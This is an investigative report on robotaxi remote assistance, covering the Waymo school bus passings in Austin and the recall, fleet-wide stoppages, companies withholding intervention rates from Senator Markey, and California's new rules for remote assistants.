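The largest stoppage reported elsewhere was in Wuhan on the evening of March 31, when more than 100 robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu stopped, some of them in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Police attributed it to a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), which reported no injuries, though Caixin Global (2026) mentioned minor collisions. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi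 licenses* reported that China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles. If the police were right, more remote staff would not have prevented the stoppage, but like the blackout, it showed how one fault can stop many cars at once.

On July 4, dozens of Waymos were again stranded in San Francisco, this time in heavy traffic after the fireworks. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A remote agent can advise a stationary car but can't recharge it, so a car that waits long enough will need a tow. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) also pointed to unexpectedly large crowds and the number of private cars. Uber, which blamed Waymo for several obstructions, competes with it for rides in the city.

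Lurie then asked the state for stricter rules, citing both July 4 and the December outage. The mayor's letter mentioned reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). If those reports were accurate, this was a serious failure, because first responders rely on being able to drive a car away by hand when remote help is slow. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons.

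Federal officials became involved the same month, when NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* announced a call to action. In its letter to the industry, the agency described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, including by blocking ambulances. The letter was about the industry in general, not the December outage. Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reports that on July 28 Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews.

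Smaller stoppages continued in November, when several Waymos stalled on flooded streets (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). At the end of that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars. One of the two faults was that they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). That fault would matter in another blackout. Police directed traffic by hand at some San Francisco intersections during the December blackout, and a car at such an intersection has to obey the officer instead of treating the dark signal as a four-way stop.

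## When the remote answer is wrong: the Austin school bus

Remote staff answered too late during the San Francisco blackout. About three weeks later, a remote agent gave a Waymo in Austin, Texas, a wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus while children were boarding. It hit nobody. Federal investigators published the question the car sent and the agent's reply, so outsiders can examine this mistake in more detail than most.

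### The morning of January 12

The details come from the NTSB's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), dated March 3. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an Austin Independent School District bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side, were out. The weather was clear and the road dry. East Oltorf Street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider, so drivers in both directions had to stop.

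An empty Waymo coming the other way in the left eastbound through-lane was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo's side of the road, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, bringing the total to six vehicles.

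Some news reports changed details that matter. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing cars "prompted" the Waymo to ask. This is possible, since traffic passing a bus is some evidence that its signals are off, but the NTSB did not link the two or make clear whether the Waymo asked before or after the first three cars passed. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) wrongly put the Waymo behind the bus. The Waymo was facing the bus from the side with the stop arms, so its cameras should have had a fairly good view, although the westbound cars drove between the two and may have briefly blocked the view.

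The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have misread the video or been swayed by the traffic that kept moving. Flashing lights are also dark part of the time, so a quick look can miss them.

The wording of the question may also have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a "No" could be an answer to either. The agent would have been less likely to make a mistake if the question had been "Is the stop arm out?"

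### The earlier passings and the recall

Waymos had been passing stopped school buses for months. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on October 17. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that there had been similar incidents.

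The Atlanta case led Austin's school district to review its stop-arm camera video. The district found violations that none of its bus drivers had reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By late November, it had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students travelled to and from school. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to stop driving at those hours, according to Shepardson, but it filed a recall on December 10.

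The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which Waymo had already updated over the air between November 5 and 17. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It designs the ADS to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do. After that, a Waymo waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. The corrected software prioritizes staying stopped for a bus with active signals.

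This explanation is specific and believable, but it may not cover every case in Austin. The district counted violations from the first week of classes in August, while Waymo dated the first known event caused by this fault to September 22.

The district also reported five passings in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some cars did not receive the update until November 17, so these passings are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last from November 14. The passings in December and January are harder for Waymo to explain. By early January the district had counted about two dozen incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), and the car on East Oltorf Street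 passed a school bus eight weeks after Waymo finished the update.

### Software failures and the agent's failure

The recalled fault probably did not cause the passing on January 12. That fault made a car leave when the ADS determined that the car was in the way, and Waymo's explanation involves no remote staff. On East Oltorf Street, the car stopped, sent a question to a remote agent, and left only after the agent answered. An update that changes the car's priorities around a school bus can't help much if the car has just received an agent's answer that there is no school bus with active signals.

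The agent's failure is simple. The bus was displaying its signals, and the agent answered that it was not.

The software failed in two ways. First, the ADS could not recognise, in daylight, a school bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. This was the lesser failure, because the car responded well to the uncertainty by stopping and requesting remote help. If no agent had been free, it would presumably have stayed stopped until the bus left, so a slow answer would have been better in Austin, even though slow answers caused so much trouble in San Francisco.

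Second, the ADS acted on the answer and kept going. The stop arms were still out as the car approached, so the evidence against the answer should have been getting stronger. Neither the NTSB nor Waymo has disclosed whether the ADS was still checking the bus's signals at that point, or whether an agent's answer ends the check.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Waymo requires retraining after a mistake, which may improve one agent's work. But the next agent will see the same question about a similar bus, and the car will treat the answer the same way unless Waymo also changes the software.

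### Can the car refuse a wrong answer?

Five weeks after the robotaxi passed the school bus, Waymo assured Markey that the ADS "can also reject RA [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate". Markey's office says that all seven companies gave a similar assurance and that the Austin case "casts doubt" on it.

The assurance is most convincing for suggested paths, because the ADS can usually detect an obstacle in the way. The ADS has much weaker grounds to reject an answer to its own question. It asked about the bus because its own evidence did not settle the matter, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's "No".

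An invented example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that the ADS puts the chance of active signals at 60%, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. In 1,000 scenes like this:

- The signals are active in 600, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 12 of them.
- The signals are inactive in 400, and agents correctly answer "No" in 392 of them.

Of the 404 "No" answers, 12 (about 3%) are wrong. An ADS that initially rated "yes" as more likely should therefore assign "no" a 97% probability after receiving the agent's answer. Accepting the answer looks reasonable, but a car that did so would illegally pass a school bus about once in every 34 times it received a "No".

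If the ADS had put the probability that the signals were active at 99%, about two-thirds of the "No" answers would be wrong, and the car should stay stopped. But an ADS that confident would have little reason to request help. The ADS's ability to reject answers therefore protects people least in the unclear scenes that remote assistance is meant for.

Waymo could compensate by requiring more evidence for a "No", for example by asking a second agent. A wrong "No" can endanger a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" makes the car wait behind or opposite a bus for perhaps a minute. If the two agents' mistakes were independent, the 12 wrong answers in the example would fall to 0.24, or about one in 4,000 scenes. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people watching the same poor video may make the same mistake. A second opinion also takes up staff time, but questions about school buses are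 probably rare enough to make this practical.

As another safeguard, the ADS can still brake for a person while it is acting on a wrong answer. In its recall report, Waymo wrote that the sensors and software for avoiding people remained fully functional while its cars drove past buses. That should protect a child in plain view, but the law requires everyone to stop because a child may step out from in front of the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see them in time. In one of the Austin violations, a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

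Wrong answers from remote workers seem to have got past the car's checks before. In January 2024, a Waymo waiting at an intersection in San Francisco started forward while its light was red. A moped rider lost control, fell and slid in front of the car without touching it, according to Waymo's report to the regulator, available as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Koopman was probably referring to this incident when he wrote that a person telling a Waymo the colour of a light had contributed to a mishap. The remote worker's part is less well documented than in Austin, but in both cases a car that was stopped and in no danger broke a traffic rule it was designed to follow, because it had the wrong information about a signal.

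### Markey's questions about the agent

Markey's office asked whether the Austin agent held a US driver's licence, whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information, and why the car had followed unsafe guidance. The agent was in Michigan, according to the NTSB page that the office cited. A reader could easily assume from the first two questions that the agent was in the Philippines, because they appear in a report that strongly criticises Waymo's use of staff abroad.

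This largely answers the question about the licence, because Waymo accepts Philippine licences only from its agents in the Philippines. The NTSB did not mention the agent's licence.

A slow overseas link can't explain the wrong answer either. The bus's stop arms were still out when the Waymo passed, so even a picture a full second old would probably have shown the same signals. The connection may have been unusually bad that morning, but if so, the problem was inside the United States.

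Unfamiliarity with Texas law is an equally poor explanation. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, as CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* pointed out. The agent also didn't need to know the law to answer the car's query, which was only about what the agent could see.

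The Austin case is therefore evidence neither for nor against remote staff abroad, because one mistake by an agent in Michigan can't show how often agents in either country make mistakes. But it supports Markey's more general claim that remote staff affect safety. The car had stopped legally, and one word from an agent led it to break the law beside a group of children. Markey's third question, about why the car followed the advice, is the one still unanswered.

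Waymo could have addressed the Austin case in February. Markey had asked about crashes, near misses and disengagements involving remote assistance, but McNamara declined to list any. Passing the bus without a crash might not have met Markey's definition. Waymo may also have been unable to discuss the case freely, since the NTSB generally restricts what parties to an investigation can release, but McNamara did not give that as a reason. The public learned of the agent's answer from the NTSB two weeks later.

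### What investigators have done since

The NTSB, which can recommend safety measures but not order them, has continued to add cases. In its March findings, it mentioned a Waymo that passed a bus on a special-needs route in Austin on January 14. The agency added another case after a Waymo passed a bus there on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. It has not reported that remote staff played a part in either incident.

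By September 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause of the January 12 passing. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in early 2027 at the soonest.

NHTSA has more power, because it can press a company to recall its cars again. On November 6, 2026, it replaced its preliminary evaluation with a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymos. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished the update. The agency will also look for the causes of those later incidents.

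The majority of incidents could have happened after the fix even if the rate had fallen. The faulty software had been in most of the fleet for only about two months before the fix was complete, while the period afterwards included most of a school year. NHTSA kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. But the agency described a large number of incidents overall, and a fix that fully worked would have left few afterwards.

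Waymo has mostly replied by comparing its cars with human drivers. In December 2025 it said that the update had made them better than humans around school buses. In January, Peña repeated the company's confidence in this and added that none of the incidents had involved a collision. Human drivers do badly too. Five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, and Education Week (2026) reported that some security videos show people driving past buses alongside automated vehicles. Waymo's safety board considered the rate at which humans illegally pass buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include that rate or Waymo's own, so readers can't check the comparison.

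When the NTSB published its findings in March, Waymo said it appreciated the agency's work. In November, the company responded to news of the recall query by saying it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation produces a citation only if somebody notices it and writes a ticket. The Austin district documented 19 violations, but NHTSA's summary lists only eight citations from it, a difference Bot Mutiny could not explain.

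None of these replies addresses the agent's answer or the car's decision to act on it. NHTSA could address both through its query if it finds out how many of the later passings followed an answer from remote staff. If hardly any did, the November software fix was inadequate, but if many did, Waymo also has to change the questions its cars send to remote staff and how much the cars rely on the answers.

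## How often staff step in and what else was withheld

All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, according to his office. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many answers its remote agents give in a week, so the Austin agent's mistaken "No" doesn't show whether those agents are careless or almost always right.

### What each company held back

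McNamara withheld the frequency of requests, incidents involving remote assistance, and internal policies, including the number of vehicles per operator. In Tesla's March letter, Steakley left the same questions unanswered, along with the one on latency. Tesla's February comments contain none of this information, but Judge Mason's questions about remote support were about helping passengers out of a stopped car.

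The table shows what the seven companies wrote to Markey.

| Company | Frequency | Incidents involving remote staff | Vehicles per operator | Internal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld, but gave staff on duty and fleet size | Withheld |
| Tesla | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Aurora | "Varies" | None described | Not given | List of topics they cover |
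| May Mobility | Withheld | Withheld, with a link to federal crash data | Withheld | Withheld |
| Motional | Not given | No crash or near miss | Not given | Not given |
| Nuro | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | Referred to its public crash reports | Not given | Not given |

The last column slightly overstates how much the companies withheld. Markey's question on policies also covered speed limits for remote staff and plans for a lost connection. Tesla disclosed its 10 mph limit in answer to another question, and Waymo described what its cars do when they lose contact. Neither company provided the underlying documents.

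### Do the reasons hold up?

Waymo's reasons for withholding answers varied by question. McNamara wrote that data on how often staff step in would reveal to competitors the company's engineering progress, its plans for growth and how its customer service works. For the questions about incidents and policies, but not frequency, he added that disclosure would create a national security risk.

Request rates by city and month could show competitors, for example, which places are still difficult for Waymo's software. One yearly average for the whole fleet would reveal much less. Waymo has also already disclosed the direction of the rate, since McNamara wrote that improvements to the ADS had "materially reduced" requests per mile.

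His other argument was that the number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well the ADS performs. This argument is better, because a Waymo may send a request when it could proceed without help, and it usually resolves the question before an agent answers. Suppose two fleets each drive 1,000 miles. The first sends 100 requests and resolves 90 itself, so it needs ten answers. The second sends 20 requests and needs an answer to every one. Counting requests makes the first fleet look five times as dependent on people, although it needs half as many answers.

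However, Markey had also asked how often human input changed the vehicle's plan. McNamara's objection doesn't apply to that, because a rate of answered requests that changed the plan would leave out the questions the car resolved alone. The rate would still miss some important help, such as an agent confirming that a traffic light is dark. This may not change the car's plan, but cars waited at intersections for that confirmation during the San Francisco blackout. Waymo could count confirmations separately.

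Waymo told the CPUC that classifying requests requires expert review. That is a good reason not to classify every request, but Waymo already checks samples of its agents' work and could estimate the share from a sample.

May Mobility told Markey that the rate at which its staff step in changes quickly as its technology improves, and that companies measure such rates differently, so the numbers could mislead. This is a fair reason not to rank companies by their rates. It matters less when tracking one company over time, and a shared definition would remove much of the problem.

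The case for secrecy is weaker for incidents. McNamara wrote that Waymo, unlike some other companies, does not ask the federal regulator to keep its collision descriptions confidential. The additional information Markey wanted was therefore mostly about near misses, disengagements and the role of remote staff. Detailed logs might help someone trick a car into repeating a mistake, but a date, a place and an outcome would be of little use for that.

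Tesla's crash descriptions would give a competitor little advantage. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* in July that Tesla had submitted four more crash reports to NHTSA, including one that it formally classified as a remote operator collision. Learning that a Tesla operator had hit a fence or a tree stump would hardly help a rival improve its own software.

Waymo's weakest confidentiality claim is about staffing ratios. McNamara listed "operator-to-vehicle ratios" as confidential, but the same letter gave the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors in 2025 that it had one remote operator for every 20 vehicles and aimed for one per 30 by the end of the year, according to the website Human Progress. Waymo may have a better case for keeping its staffing by city and hour private.

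Internal policies deserve the most protection. A manual that explains how agents log in, or what a car does when it loses its connection, could help an attacker, and writing one takes years of experience. But Aurora named the subjects its policies cover without publishing the policies themselves, so a summary was possible.

The only reason Steakley gave for Tesla's omissions was that answering would reveal trade secrets and confidential practices fundamental to the company's competitive position. This is hard to accept for latency, since five of Tesla's competitors each gave Markey at least one latency figure.

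Some of the companies also objected to the form of the request. McNamara pointed out that a letter to a senator may be published without any legal protection for its contents. Aurora offered a briefing that would protect its proprietary information, and Tesla proposed discussing other ways to address Markey's concerns. A confidential briefing could satisfy an official checking whether the cars are safe, but it wouldn't help passengers or city governments, and Markey had asked on behalf of the public as well as Congress.

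### Markey's and Cummings's replies

Markey's office replied that companies that advertise autonomy should tell the public how much human help their cars receive. It called Tesla's refusal "especially concerning", partly because Tesla's operators can drive a car remotely and partly because the company has used names such as "Full Self-Driving" for a system that needs constant supervision.

The first of these points is strong. An operator taking over a Tesla and driving it is a clearly defined event, whereas Waymo can argue that a request is ambiguous. Tesla could therefore publish the number of takeovers without any dispute over what counts as help. Outsiders also need that number to calculate a crash rate.

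According to Tangermann, in *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, Missy Cummings told Wired she suspects companies keep remote assistance quiet because openness would show "how not-capable these systems really are". Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University who used to advise the federal road safety regulator, added that if people knew how often assistants interacted with the cars, they would see how far away true autonomy is.

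Cummings may be right about the motive, but a company would also have a reason to hide a harmless number that the public was likely to misread. People had already misread such a number from Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later closed. Koopman wrote in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that people treated Cruise's frequent need for human help as "something of a scandal", although other companies also needed help and had good reasons for it.

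The refusals are therefore only weak evidence that the rates are high. They are still some evidence, because Waymo publishes its safety record when it compares well with that of human drivers, and a very low rate of human help would also be good publicity.

Neither critic thinks asking for help is a fault in itself. Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA that remote staff "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, Cummings said after the San Francisco blackout that the whole point of remote operations is to have people available when the system doesn't respond as it should. A car that sometimes needed help but never asked for it would be more worrying than one that did ask.

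### What 70 agents could handle

Waymo's published figures allow a rough estimate of the highest possible rate of remote assistance. Its cars drive about four million miles a week, and 70 posts filled around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. That is about one hour of agent work for every 340 miles.

If each answer takes 30 seconds, an agent who never pauses can give 120 answers an hour. Over 340 miles, that would be one answer every 2.8 miles. Waymo's fleet drives about ten miles per paid trip, including empty miles, so the average trip would involve three or four answers at that rate.

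This is an upper limit based on an assumed handling time, and the true rate could be far lower. The table shows how much the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Answers per agent per hour | Miles per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds each, always busy | 120 | 2.8 |
| 60 seconds each, always busy | 60 | 5.7 |
| 30 seconds each, busy half the time | 60 | 5.7 |
| 30 seconds each, busy a tenth of the time | 12 | 28 |

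In practice, agents can't be busy all the time, because requests would then regularly queue as they did during the blackout. Some of the 70 also handle collisions or check cabins, and a car may resolve its own question before the agent studying the scene can answer. All of this reduces the number of driving questions they can answer. But many requests are multiple-choice, and if a typical answer took only ten seconds, the ceiling would rise to about one answer per mile.

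The estimate also covers only requests that staff answered. If the ADS resolved 80% of its requests alone, one possible reading of McNamara's "vast majority", the cars would send five requests for every answer they received.

The ratio of about 43 cars to each agent doesn't show how often cars need help either. Human Progress argued that having 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles shows that the system handles the vast majority of situations without asking for human input. Agents can't be driving the whole fleet by remote control at that ratio. But at 30 seconds per answer, one agent could help each of 43 cars about every 21 minutes, which most people would consider frequent.

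A ratio also depends on how many cars are parked or charging and how many spare agents the company keeps for emergencies. Adding agents after the blackout, for example, might have been sensible, but it would have made Waymo's ratio look worse even if its cars needed no more help than before.

### Cruise's figures and the former Waymo worker

Cruise did disclose a rate. In November 2023, a month after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, The New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise then told CNBC that its cars started a remote session about every four to five miles, often before it was clear they needed help, and that sessions took up 2 to 4% of driving time.

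We can use those two figures to estimate how long a session lasted. If a car averages 12 mph, an assumed speed for a dense city, it takes about 22 minutes to drive 4.5 miles. Between 2 and 4% of that time is roughly 27 to 54 seconds, so 30 seconds is a plausible handling time for Waymo, although its tools may be faster and its questions quicker to answer.

Waymo's staffing does not rule out a rate like Cruise's. One answer every 4.5 miles would mean nearly 890,000 answers a week. These would keep the agents busy 63% of the time if each took 30 seconds, but would need more hours than the agents work if each took 54 seconds. Waymo's rate of answers is probably lower than Cruise's rate of sessions was, because its agents have other duties and need spare time for surges, but the published numbers aren't enough to calculate how much lower.

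A much older account suggests less frequent help. In its February letter, Markey's office cited a 2021 Reuters article in which an anonymous former Waymo worker described having to "disengage" the driving system and intervene around 30 times a day. If today's agents gave 30 answers in an eight-hour shift, Waymo's cars would receive one about every 91 miles. But this is one worker's recollection of a much smaller fleet, and the number of cars that worker supported is unknown.

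Markey's office contrasted one worker's 30 daily interventions with the 21 disengagements Waymo had reported for more than 600,000 miles in 2020, and said the reason for the discrepancy was unclear. Much of the gap probably exists because the two figures measure different things.

In California's testing reports, a disengagement means the car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or because a test driver had to take over for safety. When a car asks remote staff which lane is closed, the ADS stays on, so the company doesn't report a disengagement, however often the car asks for help. The 2020 figure also covered only testing in California, while Waymo's public driverless service was in Arizona. The worker's use of "disengage" is still puzzling, because Waymo says its ADS stays in control during remote assistance. The worker may have used the word loosely or had a different job.

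The same confusion appears in more recent comparisons. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, wrote that Waymo's cars could go nearly 20,000 miles before the computer disengaged and Zoox's 60,000, while Nuro's could not go 700 miles "without human intervention". These figures leave out answers from remote staff, so they don't show that a Waymo drives 20,000 miles without human help, though they may be useful for comparing how often test drives went wrong.

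Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, and that the share has since fallen to about 6%. It attributes the drop to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles, which is believable. But these shares don't show how often its cars need help.

Suppose that Motional's cars once needed help 100 times over a certain distance, 90 times because of obstacles and ten times for other reasons, and that the share caused by obstacles then fell to 6%. If the cars still needed help ten times for other reasons, the total would have fallen to about 11. If they still needed help 90 times because of obstacles, the total would have risen to 1,500. The first possibility fits Motional's explanation much better, but only the total could confirm it.

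### The nearest public numbers

None of the seven companies seems to have published a request rate since Markey's report. The closest public figures are the counts of long stops in the quarterly reports that robotaxi companies send to the CPUC.

San Francisco had argued for broader reporting in the proceeding that led to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The city said it could be helpful to report every call for remote assistance, even if not every call meant that something was wrong. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only stopped cars that someone had to retrieve manually.

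The commission chose a compromise that requires companies to give details of each stoppage event of two minutes or more, and monthly fleet figures that also include stoppage events of 30 seconds or more. Neither set includes requests that an agent answers within ten seconds or while the car is still moving. The data can therefore show how often help was slow or difficult, but not the total number of requests.

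*Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026), a study of California's robotaxi service, describes the published reports as "highly redacted" because of the companies' confidentiality claims. The monthly totals for trips, passengers and miles remain visible, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its stoppage data, except for the count for the blackout.

Zoox's public files contain more. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks these reports, counted 935 entries from April to June 2026, each for one stoppage of a Zoox driverless car. Zoox recorded about 36,000 trips in those months, or roughly 39 trips for every long stop. The cars must have needed remote or physical help at least that often, and they may have received quick answers from staff many more times.

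Zoox also reported 671 stoppages in cars with a human driver on board, although those cars account for only 771 entries in its trip records. That is close to one stoppage per trip, compared with one per 39 trips for the driverless cars. Zoox may use the cars with drivers to test harder streets or newer software, or it may record their stops differently. Waymo and May Mobility could reasonably cite this difference to show that a rate can mislead if the company doesn't explain what the cars were doing.

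## Who checks the programs: audits, state rules and Congress

The public can't tell from the published data how well remote assistance works, so it depends on people who can see the companies' records. Until 2026, few outsiders could. The industry had written its own guidelines, and one auditor had checked Waymo against them. California adopted detailed rules on remote staff in April 2026 and another law in September, while Congress was still considering bills.

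### The industry's guidelines

Waymo and Aurora cited SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) to Markey. The 25-page document explains what remote assistants do, which events may trigger a request, what data a vehicle can send and what training companies should consider.

AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes an example from the best practice. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary lines on the road lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle is not normally allowed to drive. The ADS sends its camera and other sensor data to an assistant, who confirms that it can follow the lines. The ADS then drives around the equipment.

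The consortium does not consider remote assistance safety-critical. It does not expect assistants to notice a danger and intervene, because the vehicle remains fully responsible for driving safely. Koopman, later a sharp critic of Waymo, called the document "useful and timely". He told AutoVision News that frequent requests for help might be a cost problem for a company but not a safety problem. He thought the danger would come from a vehicle that should have asked for help but instead "is driving confused without realizing it".

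The Austin school bus case shows that remote assistants can also create hazards, even if they may have no duty to spot them. The Waymo in that case did request help, and it broke the law because the assistant's answer was wrong.

AutoVision News (2023) listed Waymo, Aurora, Motional and Zoox as core members of the consortium in 2023, but not Tesla. Members must agree unanimously before the consortium publishes a best practice (SAE Update, 2024). This makes it likely that companies can follow the guidelines, but it also lets any member block one it finds inconvenient.

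In August, the consortium added SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), which covers how companies train, qualify and assess their remote assistants. The document came too late for the audit of Waymo, which had finished the previous year.

### The audit of Waymo

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance over several months. The auditors reviewed how Waymo trains agents and runs the programme, and spent several days watching operations on site. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices follow the 2023 best practice. They also audited how Waymo manages its safety case, the structured argument and evidence a company uses to show that its cars are safe enough for public roads.

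Waymo did not say who paid for the audit, but it probably commissioned the audit itself, since Peña called it "a fundamental part of our safety strategy". Companies often pay for their own certification, and the results can still have value. But Waymo published only a summary in a blog post and did not disclose which centre the auditors visited, how many requests they watched or whether they found any weaknesses.

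An audit like this can show that a company has sensible written procedures and that its staff follow them. For example, an auditor could check that agents receive only the types of request Waymo has certified them to handle. But it doesn't show how often agents are right, or how long cars wait when hundreds of requests arrive together. The San Francisco blackout came about a month after the announcement, and the wrong answer in Austin three weeks after that. These incidents make Waymo's description of the audit, as verifying "over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence", look exaggerated. Neither disproves the auditors' conclusion, because a company can follow best practice and still have too few agents when requests surge.

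### Does California require a US licence?

Tesla told the California Public Utilities Commission in February that the state's DMV required all remote operators to hold valid US driver's licences. About half of Waymo's remote agents hold Philippine licences. If Tesla was right, Waymo either was breaking the rules in California, its largest state market, or had an exemption.

Tesla's statement was doubtful even then. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) explained that a remote operator could be someone outside the driver's seat who can perform the dynamic driving task or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. A Waymo agent who only answers questions does not clearly fit either description. In addition, the old definitions in California DMV's *California Code of Regulations* applied to the article on testing, but Waymo carries paying passengers under a deployment permit.

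The California DMV replaced its old term on April 28, 2026. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* now distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers and sets different requirements for each.

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Gives the vehicle information, advice or revised goals | Performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time |
| Licence | "A valid driver's license" | A valid licence for that type of vehicle, held for three years |
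| Driving record | No requirement | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash with an injury or death, and no conviction for drunk or drugged driving in ten years |
| Training | Certification for each type of request | Certification for each type of driving task |

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to companies with deployment permits, so the requirements now cover Waymo's agents. The text doesn't limit "valid" licences to American ones. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the DMV confirmed to a legislative committee that it accepts foreign licences, which allows remote staff to work abroad. Tesla therefore either overstated the old rule or described one that no longer exists.

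The two definitions don't fully settle Koopman's question about who is driving. The DMV counts recognising and classifying objects as part of the dynamic driving task, so Koopman could argue that the Austin agent was driving remotely when judging whether a school bus had its signals on. The DMV would probably still call the agent a remote assistant, because the agent advised a vehicle in a situation it could not manage, which is almost exactly how the DMV defines that role.

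The rules do little to address Markey's concerns about tired or intoxicated staff. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must follow federal limits on working hours and join a drug and alcohol testing programme. As the California State Assembly noted, remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit on hours. Taxi drivers in the state, however, must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving. The qualifications for remote assistants do not include limits on hours or drug tests.

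### What companies must tell the DMV and the CPUC

The new rules give the DMV much of the information that the companies withheld from Markey. A company that applies for a driverless permit must now submit a safety case that describes what triggers a request for help, how long staff take to respond, and the average and maximum latency. It must also describe how it tested that its operations can cope with those delays. Waymo already has a deployment permit but needs an updated safety case to change certain terms of it.

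The DMV's safety case requirements set no maximum latency or response time. The department can refuse a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The law firm added that the DMV may have outside experts review a safety case, under contracts that keep it confidential.

Companies must also explain to the DMV how they assign requests and decide how many remote assistants they need at a given time. Before December 2025, such an explanation could have exposed a weak plan for a citywide power cut. But the rules don't set a minimum number of staff, so their effect depends on how critically the DMV reads the explanation.

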